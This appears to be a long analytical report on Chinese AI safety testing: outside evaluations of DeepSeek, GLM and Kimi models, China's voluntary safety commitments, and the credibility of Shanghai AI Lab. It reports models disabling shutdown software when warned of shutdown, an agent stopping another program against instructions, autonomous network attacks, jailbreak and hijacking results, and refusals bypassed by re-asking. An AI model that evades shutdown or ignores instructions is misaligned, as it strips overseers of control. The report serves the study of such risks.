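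K3's one success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. If the true rate is 10%, though, an attacker who made seven attempts would have a better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%). The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because it had a deliberate attack route and no defenders, and K3 started with access to it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

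K3 did less well at developing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench tests this on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

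The laboratory's green zone for autonomous hacking may have been right for the models it tested, but it can't be assumed to apply to K3. The laboratory would need to run K3 on its own benchmark to assign it a zone.

DeepSeek has since claimed a further advance in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report that presents the model as the best open one on cybersecurity tasks. That claim needs an outside test, because DeepSeek's last published benchmarks favored its own model. They put V4 about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI, using tests it had committed to in advance, measured a gap of eight months.

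### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards as well as ability. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check the setup.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that required it to build working exploits, even though each task allowed up to 300 turns. UK AISI and CAISI later found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, but staff got past the refusals by asking again.

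These results support the laboratory's choice to test hacking with the models' safeguards on, since the safeguards of recent Chinese open-weight models apparently block very little of it. The results also show that a refusal test of openly malicious requests can overstate how safe a model is, because an attacker can leave out the malicious intent and describe only the technical task.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The laboratory found a similar pattern in 2025, when Chinese models refused less than similar Western ones in most comparisons. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, and did not check whether the answers were correct. Its test therefore adds newer evidence about refusals but does not establish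 whether GLM-5.2 knows enough to help someone make a weapon.

Part of the gap with American models comes from filters outside the model. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that public users encounter and GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how someone who downloads the weights would run it. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own filter and close some of the gap, but an attacker wouldn't. CAISI also didn't test copies with refusals removed, so its results measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

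GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. None of 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against it, across emails, calendar events and documents. When CAISI used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American proprietary ones. A Chinese open-weight model can evidently be made much harder to hijack than R1-0528 was, so the 2025 figures shouldn't be generalized to all Chinese models.

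SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, reached a harsher overall judgement. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind in safety. CAISI's findings on biology and exploit development fit that description, but its findings on openly malicious requests and public hijacking attacks don't. CAISI's own description of the model's safeguards and security as "mixed" therefore seems fairer.

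### DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the off switch

Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 for loss of control, running 34 evaluations of whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times reports in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests where it was warned of imminent shutdown. The figure fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

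The drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and treated the shutdown software as an obstacle. Fangcun's researchers interpret it similarly. A company that deploys the model can prevent most of the failures by adding one instruction, but an agent that runs thousands of jobs could still fail often at the remaining 2% rate. Explicit instructions also don't always work. In another long task, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere with it.

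There are two reasons to be cautious about the percentages. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. And Fangcun tested through DeepSeek's public interface from 4 to 25 October, although DeepSeek released this version only on 17 October. Fangcun may have used the earlier days to test older models for comparison, but it should say which version produced which result.

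V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. Global Times emphasises this improvement and reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the newspaper that the problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. That is plausible, but showing it would require running the same 34 evaluations on several companies' models.

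The laboratory's most similar experiment is on self-replication. It placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone in 2025 and added the threat of termination in 2026. Like Fangcun's test, the experiment puts an agent under pressure and gives it a way to keep running. But a model could easily pass the laboratory's test and fail Fangcun's, because copying itself to another machine takes technical skill as well as the inclination, while switching off a monitoring program may take very little skill.

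### The findings side by side

| Risk area | Laboratory's finding | Outside finding | Same model? | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | R1-0528 solved 25%; green | CAISI: 35.5% | Yes | On the zone, but not on the score |
| Autonomous attacks | No model completed a full attack chain | UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 completed one in 1 of 10 attempts | No | Newer evidence has overtaken the laboratory's |
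| Dangerous requests, asked directly | Chinese models refused fewer biology questions in most comparisons | CAISI: GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than American models | No | Yes, in direction |
| Dangerous requests, with a jailbreak | R1-0528 refused 84.5% of openly dangerous biology questions without one | CAISI: R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests with one | Yes | They measured different things |
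| Agent hijacking | Not among its risk areas | CAISI: R1-0528 was 12 times as vulnerable as American models; CAISI: public attacks failed against GLM-5.2 | No | No basis for comparison |
| Chemistry | Yellow zone not ruled out for most models | No comparable test | No | Unchecked |
| Persuasion | Most models yellow | No comparable test | No | Unchecked |
| Loss of control | Some reasoning models yellow for self-replication | Fangcun AI, in The Straits Times: V4.1 Flash disabled shutdown software in 39% of warning tests | No | Both found cause for concern, through different tests |

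## The Chinese industry's safety commitments and the laboratory's part in them

Six of the seven Chinese developers whose models Shanghai AI Lab has tested have signed voluntary commitments to test their own models before release. The laboratory helped launch a revised version of those commitments in July 2025. Neither version requires a company to give the laboratory a model, wait for its results or act on its risk zones.

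### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

The commitments come from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT, a state think tank under the same ministry, serves as the alliance's secretariat.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 companies as its first signatories: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Z.AI, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), 01.AI, 360, 4Paradigm, Ant, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime. The English copy calls DeepSeek "DeepQuest" and MiniMax "Shanghai Xiyu", so a reader searching for either company by its usual name could easily miss it.

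Companies in this first group of signatories made 15 of the 16 Chinese models on the main lists of the laboratory's two reports. The other model, Kimi-K2, came from Moonshot AI, which isn't among these signatories but may have signed later. The laboratory isn't among them either, although it releases its own models.

The companies' six commitments closely resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies signed around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese signatory. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds some identical wording in the two texts and thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The numerals below refer to the six Chinese commitments.

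| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (I) | Name a responsible leader, set up a safety team and manage risks from development through deployment | Build organisational structures for the safety of frontier models |
| Thresholds (I) | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Set thresholds for severe risks |
| Response to a high risk (I) | Outline how the company identifies and reduces risks | Say what the company will do if a model crosses a threshold |
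| Open source (I) | Take "appropriate" safety measures | No specific undertaking |
| Testing (II) | Have specialists attack the model to find weaknesses before each release or update | Have specialists attack the model to find severe threats |
| Data and infrastructure (III, IV) | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, run penetration tests and plan for incidents | Less detailed |
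| Transparency (V) | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limitations and risks | Disclose capabilities, limitations and risks |
| Research (VI) | Study risks from agents and robots, and share the findings | Study the risks of frontier models |

The testing commitment overlaps little with what the laboratory measures. For large models, companies promise to prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests mostly check whether a model does its job reliably, and the laboratory leaves reliability failures out of its reports. A company could therefore keep its testing promise in full without checking whether its model can break into a server or help someone make a weapon.

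The commitment allows a company's own staff to run these tests, and it does not require a minimum budget for the attack or publication of the results.

The commitments address open source in a single clause. The signatories don't define "appropriate" measures, and they don't promise to test modified copies of a model or release weights in stages. Refusal training, which attackers can often undo, might satisfy the clause. Still, Singer counts the clause as an advantage over the Seoul commitments, and it makes sense for an industry that publishes so many of its models.

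### Thresholds and halting development

The two sets of commitments differ most in what a company promises to do about a model that is too dangerous. In Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks and to explain how they would respond if a model reached one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

The closest thing to a threshold in the Chinese commitments is the "risk baseline", which each company sets to suit its own circumstances. Companies don't have to publish their baselines, and the commitments set no consequence for crossing them.

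Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was promoting AI as a source of growth and trying to show that it wouldn't overregulate the industry. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratory is also state-backed and published its own red lines in July 2025. In setting red lines, the laboratory's framework is much closer to the Seoul commitments than to the Chinese industry's.

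The Seoul promises led to published policies. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share elements such as capability thresholds. The twelve developers include South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but no Chinese company, not even Z.AI, which signed in Seoul. Z.AI has since helped write the companion to Framework 2.0 for open-weight models, but that document advises developers in general and doesn't bind Z.AI to a threshold for its next release.

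A signature or a published policy is also weak evidence of good practice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments, while xAI had signed the Seoul ones and was among the twelve developers with a published policy.

### The July 2025 version

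Yu Xiaohui, president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, released the revised commitments in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, joined by representatives of Tsinghua University, the laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The revised text, CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China AI Safety Commitments Framework, 2025), has seven commitments, up from six.

The first five commitments changed very little. The new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. Companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety, share their experience of assessing and reducing risks, and help more people learn to use AI.

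The sixth commitment changed the most. Companies now promise to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". CAICT presented this as an addition on preventing frontier risks, and the commitments do now address misuse more clearly. But the text doesn't name cyberattacks, biology or any other high-risk scenario, so each company can decide what the promise covers.

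In 2024 the companies promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The 2025 revision dropped that phrase, and none of its commitments refers to loss of control. The omission is odd because the laboratory revised its 2025 report, which includes experiments on self-replication and scheming, on the same day that its representative helped release the commitments. Whatever influence the laboratory had on the drafting, the commitments also don't include the red lines, yellow lines and risk zones from its method.

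### The laboratory's links and CAICT's job

Formally, the 2025 commitments are an initiative of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. CnAISDA describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) finds that it mainly represents China in international discussions. When the paper was written, CnAISDA didn't appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently, as the British and American institutes do.

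The laboratory's part in the release suggests that it belongs to this network, since the network's members launched the text. Singer and colleagues give three examples of influential figures: Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; the computer scientist Andrew Yao; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, isn't among them but may still have a leading role in the network. Such a role wouldn't give him authority over the signatories, because the commitments grant none to CnAISDA's leaders.

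AIIA membership wouldn't give the laboratory any authority either. The commitments don't entitle alliance members to test one another's models, and they don't assign the laboratory a testing role.

CAICT has a much more clearly defined role than the laboratory. It leads the initiative, runs the AIIA's secretariat and promised in July 2025 to work with the signatories on disclosure and on verification through testing. A company that wants to show it is keeping its commitments would therefore normally go to CAICT. The two institutions work together elsewhere, for example in the standards group that Zhou chairs. But CAICT's certificates don't represent the laboratory's judgment, and a green-zone rating from the laboratory doesn't show that a company has kept its commitments.

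Suppose the laboratory tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and placed it in the red zone. Under the laboratory's framework, Z.AI should suspend the model's development, deployment or both. But Z.AI could leave the weights online without breaking any specific promise in the industry commitments, unless its own risk baseline covered the problem. The laboratory could publish the result and hope that customers, regulators or Z.AI reacted.

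The laboratory can already test open-weight models once they are public, but it has no guarantee of access before release. If developers also committed to giving an outside evaluator the final version of a model some weeks before publication, that would make the laboratory more useful than its place at the launch ceremony did.

CnAISDA may also matter less in future. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, predicted that a new world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main channel for international work on AI safety. The prediction looks reasonable, because a year later a national standards committee named the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform to build on in its description of China's approach to international cooperation.

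### What verification has produced

CAICT was already testing models when it made its promise. It publishes results from a safety benchmark every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, it tried various attacks on nine multimodal models, including one of DeepSeek's, and seven language models. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* praises the benchmark for its regular updates but notes that their scope had shrunk and that CAICT doesn't publicly say which companies got which scores. The July 2025 evaluation of 15 models had largely the same problem.

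Anonymous scores can show whether the industry as a whole is improving, but not whether Alibaba or Tencent kept its promise to test a particular model. They also put little pressure on a company that scores poorly.

CAICT changed its approach in 2026. According to ChinAI, it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. This would be progress if the results identify each model's version and which tests it failed. But registration is still voluntary, so developers that expect a bad result can stay away. Readers would learn something from a certificate about the model that earned it, but they couldn't tell whether a model without one had failed or had never been tested.

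Nobody appears to routinely check whether the signatories keep their promises. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) listed five tasks that still needed coordination, including making it possible for others to check and compare how companies carry out their safety commitments. The report covers many countries and doesn't single out China, but its contributors include six people from CAICT and staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, who could probably have pointed to a working Chinese system if one existed.

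### Safety results for 31 of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis has done the most thorough public check on disclosure, a count of published safety results that Reuters reported in October 2026. It covers nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. All except Moonshot and StepFun were among the first signatories of the 2024 commitments.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) says the researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a figure or substantive finding on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. The finding had to concern the specific model, so a result for the main model in a family didn't count for its other sizes and versions. A general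 statement that a company had trained or tested its models for safety didn't count either.

They found such results for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no result that met the definition.

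Arab 48 notes that DeepSeek's general document on its models and training describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and an internal system for managing risks. This description does not show how any particular model performed.

The count has several limits as a measure of whether companies kept their commitments:

- It starts in 2021, so it includes releases from almost four years before anyone signed.
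- It treats every size and version as a separate release. A company that tests its flagship and publishes five smaller versions without results scores one out of six.
- It measures only what an outsider can find and, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges, can't rule out private tests.
- It has no comparable figure for American companies, so it can't show how far behind them the Chinese ones are.

SemiAnalysis also warns against using the percentages to rank the companies, because they differ in how they name and divide their releases.

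Even allowing for the early start date, the share of releases with results is low. If only a quarter of the 857 releases, about 214, came after December 2024, and all 31 results belonged to those, the share would still be about 14%. It would reach half only if the nine companies had made no more than 62 releases between them in some 21 months, which is hard to believe when each model size counts as a separate release.

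A low rate of disclosure doesn't prove that a signatory broke its commitments. The companies promised to test models before release and to tell the public about their capabilities, limitations and potential risks. They didn't promise to publish test scores, and they may warn the public through a document as general as a service agreement. The main problem is that outsiders can't check the testing promise, because a company that ran hundreds of careful tests can look the same as one that ran none.

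A year after the first companies signed the safety commitments, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. All three had promised, directly or through a parent company, to disclose how they manage safety. They had published nothing comparable to the policies that METR counted, though they could argue that a few sentences in a technical report met their promise.

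This gap makes the laboratory's reports more valuable than its formal role suggests. The 2025 report covers cyberattacks, biology and loss of control for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer whose own results for a frontier text model covered all three. Although the laboratory's results have weaknesses, they provide evidence about these two signatories that the commitments have not produced.

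### What the government requires

Voluntary commitments in China sometimes turn into law. Singer points to recommendations and an industry pledge that AIIA working groups produced in 2019 and 2020, which became a basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The safety commitments could also become law, but the government's most recent major document on AI safety doesn't make them mandatory.

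That document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, released on 14 September under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It replaces the government's version 2.0 and is much more explicit about loss of control than the 2025 industry commitments. The risks it lists include models acquiring permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and refusing instructions. The committee cites reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts or deliberately performed worse after recognising a test.

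Like Tse and colleagues, the committee says that users can strip the safeguards out of open models and that the developer can't repair every copy. It is also concerned that outsiders find it hard to audit the safeguards of a closed model, because one company designs and controls them.

The laboratory assigns models to risk zones largely by testing them for dangerous abilities, while the committee grades risk by where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that the committee's grading has five levels, and that detailed rules for individual industries will come later. A model in the laboratory's yellow zone has no automatic place on the government's scale, because the same model could pose a low risk in a translation app and a high one in a power station.

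Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance. China's foreign ministry described its contents as recommendations, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), and SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability. If a developer's model becomes much better at hacking, the framework doesn't require the developer to run a particular test, publish a risk assessment, delay the release or consult the laboratory.

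Separate binding rules require Chinese developers to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised these rules as stronger baseline accountability, in some respects, than Western companies face. Developers must also run a large set of tests and submit the results to regulators. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says companies spend most of this effort on political and social content. He says that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration.

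These compulsory tests support SemiAnalysis's caveat about private testing, since they mean that Chinese companies almost certainly test far more than they publish. But testing whether a chatbot gives forbidden political answers doesn't show whether it can exploit a software flaw, so the compulsory tests don't fill the gap that the laboratory's reports address. They also suggest that regulation might change companies' behaviour. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. Such companies would probably publish tests of dangerous capabilities if a regulator required it, but a voluntary pledge is less likely to make them do so.

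Officials have acknowledged some of the gaps. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, calls for regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and weak safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The laboratory could plausibly provide some of the third-party checks, but neither official gives it that role.

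The first binding duty in this area may concern AI agents. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for their safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI expects it to be the first of its kind in the world. Its effect on the laboratory will depend mainly on whether it requires outside testing before release and, if so, which institutions may do it.

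## Whether a state-backed laboratory can credibly evaluate domestic firms

State backing doesn't by itself disqualify Shanghai AI Lab as a judge of Chinese models, since CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are government bodies too. An evaluator is credible if it has little to gain from a particular result and if outsiders could catch it shading one. Readers can check this with six questions:

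- Who pays for the evaluator, and who appoints its leaders?
- Does it compete with the companies it tests, or work with them?
- What access does it have to their models?
- Can it publish results that embarrass those companies?
- Can other people repeat its tests?
- Does anything happen after a bad result?

The laboratory's answers are weak on money and conflicts of interest but better on publication and repeatability.

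### Money, appointments and ties to the tested companies

The laboratory depends on the state and does more than test models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes it and the Beijing Academy of AI as state-backed labs that anchor the AI ecosystems of their cities. This position gives the laboratory a stake in the success of Chinese AI.

According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, is listed among the leaders on the website of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, has confirmed that the government backs the network. Zhou's role in presenting Chinese AI safety abroad gives him a reason to prefer test results from his laboratory that reflect well on the country.

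The source of the laboratory's money matters as much as its state backing. A general grant from the city, a ministry contract for particular tests and a fee from Alibaba would each create a different pressure. The title pages of the two test reports list no funder. Readers could judge these pressures if the laboratory stated who paid for the testing and who appoints its director.

The laboratory develops the Intern models, so it competes with the companies it tests, and it left Intern out of both samples. Rivalry could make it too hard on Qwen, although national interest could make it too lenient. Leaving out Intern is defensible because it spared the staff from grading their own work, but it also means that the laboratory has published red and yellow lines for everyone else without showing where its own models fall. Another evaluator could test the Intern models whose weights are public,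 and the laboratory could invite one to do so.

The laboratory's documented ties to the companies it tests are mostly indirect. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center helped draft a national standard on generative AI safety, published by TC260. The center's name suggests a connection with the laboratory, but the list of drafters doesn't establish one. Concordia AI, which helped write the laboratory's framework, has worked with Z.AI on the open-weight companion. The laboratory also used Alibaba's Qwen models to develop its countermeasures against hacking and persuasion.

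Standards work brings evaluators and companies together in most countries, and anyone can build on Qwen-2.5 without asking Alibaba. None of these ties shows that a company influenced a score, but they show that evaluators and developers belong to a small community. Z.AI's founders came from Tsinghua University, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. Tsinghua is also CnAISDA's hub and hosts Zhou's publication page. People who expect to serve on committees together again may soften their criticism without being asked.

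### Access, and the freedom to publish bad results

For its 2025 tests, the laboratory used weights that anyone could download and interfaces that anyone could pay to use. This access was limited, but DeepSeek and Alibaba could not have stopped the tests by refusing to cooperate.

ChinAI says CAICT updates its benchmark regularly partly because it works with the industry alliance, which persuades companies to take part. But CAICT has mostly left their names out of its published scores. Shanghai AI Laboratory can name models partly because it doesn't need the companies' consent.

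The laboratory has also published results that embarrass Chinese developers. In the self-replication experiment, its staff found that Qwen models "exhibit the greatest risk of uncontrolled replication and resource expansion". They attributed this to a combination of middling ability and too few safety constraints. Some more powerful models had enough safeguards that they replicated little. In the experiment on groups of agents committing fraud, collusion was most apparent with DeepSeek-R1-0528. Jack Clark (2025) highlighted both results in his newsletter, *Import AI 422*.

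Concordia AI's experience suggests that publishing results unfavorable to Chinese models isn't unusual. Its monitoring platform plots capability against safety for 47 models, and Chinese models score lower on safety than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that Concordia AI publishes these results from inside China, in Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty.

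There are limits to what the laboratory can publish, though, and they are probably tightest for hacking. Chinese rules govern how researchers and companies disclose software flaws. Z.AI had kept a public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 found, all of which it said were already public. It later removed the list and now says that future findings will go through state databases. Alex Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, takes this as a sign that disclosure depends on the government even when a company is willing. These rules needn't stop the laboratory from publishing a benchmark score, which doesn't reveal a new flaw, but they could stop it from publishing the logs of an agent that had found a real vulnerability. An outsider would need those logs to check the score.

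Chinese developers also say little about their own tests. DeepSeek has evaluated its models for frontier risks but hasn't released the results, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, link this secrecy to Beijing's cautious approach. The laboratory has evidently had more freedom than the companies to publish results.

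It is unclear how free the laboratory is to publish unfavorable results about domestic firms. It has published yellow ratings for Chinese models, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has never had to give a prominent Chinese model a red rating. The yellow ratings are weak evidence of whether it would publish a red one.

A red rating would bind no one, because the industry commitments give the laboratory no authority. DeepSeek was absent from the second round of those commitments, according to AI Frontiers. This weakness helps the laboratory's credibility in one way, because companies have less reason to lobby an evaluator that can't block a release. Their reason to lobby may be growing as developers sell shares to the public, since a red rating for a listed company's main product could cost its shareholders a lot of money even if no regulator acted on it. Z.AI listed in Hong Kong on 8 January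 2026 with a market value of $7 billion, three weeks before the laboratory finished testing a group of models that included the company's GLM-4.7.

### Why a sceptic would still doubt the results

The 2025 report would serve Chinese officials if they wanted to help the country's open-weight models win users abroad, even if none of its scores were falsified. In it, a respected institution tests Chinese models alongside American ones on the dangers that Western governments worry about, and finds some moderate problems but no model that crosses a red line.

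A state-backed laboratory has a motive to evaluate domestic firms favourably. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Singer and colleagues find that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about safety while prioritising AI as a source of growth. They also think the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. A report showing that China follows international practice would help with that, while a report declaring DeepSeek too dangerous to distribute would hinder growth.

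The laboratory's staff also chose the models, risk areas, tests and thresholds. In 2026 they left out DeepSeek without explanation, although a model newer than R1-0528 was available. CAISI had tested DeepSeek V3.1 in September 2025. Readers cannot tell from the published report whether the laboratory ran other tests and withheld the results.

The laboratory could be honest despite all of this. Its finding that no model crossed a red line also covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and careful researchers with a limited budget also have to choose which models to test and which thresholds to use. But the laboratory has a motive and an opportunity to favour domestic firms, which is a good reason to check its staff's choices for signs of favouritism.

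### What speaks for the laboratory, and what observers have said

The unfavourable results on Qwen and DeepSeek are the best evidence in the laboratory's favour, because they run against both the national interest and the interests of powerful companies. The suspicion that the laboratory published a few mild criticisms to make a whitewash more convincing shouldn't carry much weight without evidence that worse results exist, because the same suspicion could explain away any criticism.

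The laboratory's use of Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, is weaker evidence of its credibility than it may seem. Inspect logs each run in detail and makes the setup easier for others to reproduce, but an evaluator can still choose a limit of 30 messages that stops an agent early. The software is useful here mainly because other evaluators also use it, so institutions can compare their settings line by line. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with Inspect's standard agent and published the budget for each agent benchmark, such as one million weighted tokens for its hacking test.

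Open weights offer the strongest protection against false scores, which would be risky to publish because anyone with the hardware could expose them. CAISI's hacking results for R1-0528 put the model in the same zone as the laboratory's. Other parts of the 2025 report are much harder to repeat. Few organisations could afford another persuasion experiment with 8,913 people, and a company may withdraw a proprietary model before anyone checks its results.

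Observers outside China have been fairly positive. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the 2025 assessment thorough and wrote that its findings "rhyme" with those of Western labs. He found that it covers almost the same risks as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do when they release a model. Clark has an interest in the results because the laboratory tested two of Anthropic's models. But one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, was the only model to cross the assessment's threshold for persuasion, so he had no obvious reason to flatter the work.

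He also criticised two of its experiments as "not entirely well constructed" and declined to discuss their results. In his view, the test of dishonesty under pressure mostly measured sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, and the sandbagging test mostly measured how well models follow prompts. The laboratory based its ratings for deception and scheming on these two experiments. If he is right, a green rating in either category is little evidence of whether a model would deceive its developers, whichever country the model comes from.

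Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's study of CnAISDA, later wrote in AI Frontiers that the framework and test results were a significant step forward for Chinese risk evaluation. They singled out the laboratory's testing as a promising sign. They also judged China's safety work far less mature than that of the United States, and safety secondary to development in Chinese policy. They cite Clark on the resemblance to Western evaluations, so their agreement with him on that point isn't independent evidence.

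Clark and the Carnegie researchers assessed the laboratory's choice of topics and methods. They didn't rerun its tests or ask whether it had treated Chinese models more leniently than Western ones.

### A test for favouritism

The laboratory's easiest opportunity to favor Chinese firms was in its hacking evaluation. On PACEbench, the test of autonomous attacks, it set its yellow line at a safety score of 0.50, and every model passed. The five proprietary models, all American, scored between 0.583 and 0.833. The lowest Chinese score was 0.867, for R1-0528. A line at 0.85 would therefore have put all five American models in the yellow zone and left every Chinese model green. The staff knew the scores when they drew the line, and since no figure had an obvious scientific basis, they could have defended 0.85 about as well as 0.50.

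Other choices also disadvantaged Chinese models or favoured American ones. Averaging two question sets for biology troubleshooting kept o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 from getting a yellow rating on that test. Most Chinese models fell into the yellow zone for persuasion because the rating counted how well they persuaded another model. Reporting results for Claude Sonnet 4 only with its reasoning off probably made R1-0528 look riskier by comparison.

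The laboratory's verdict on hazardous biology and chemistry was milder than its own formulas implied, but this looks more like general caution than help for Chinese companies. By those formulas, all eight Chinese models fell on the wrong side of the line in both fields, so all eight benefited from the milder verdict. Eight of the ten Western models also benefited in biology, and nine of the ten in chemistry.

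The 2026 report contains a clearer, though small, example. The staff named two American models as examples of those that got through the first stage of a chained attack, although three Chinese models had matched them. Someone who read only the text would associate the danger with American models. But readers can check the results in the table, and the choice of two examples in one sentence may be accidental.

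The three pairs of models with similar general ability allow a more systematic comparison. The table shows which model in each pair looks riskier on six measures that have results for all three pairs. It leaves out hacking for DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, because Claude is much better at using tools.

| Measure | Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
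|---|---|---|---|
| CyBench | Level | Left out | Chinese |
| PACEbench | Level | Left out | Western |
| Refusing openly dangerous biology questions | Chinese | Chinese | Western |
| Refusing subtler biology requests | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Refusing subtler chemistry requests | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Swaying o4-mini's vote | Western | Chinese | Chinese |

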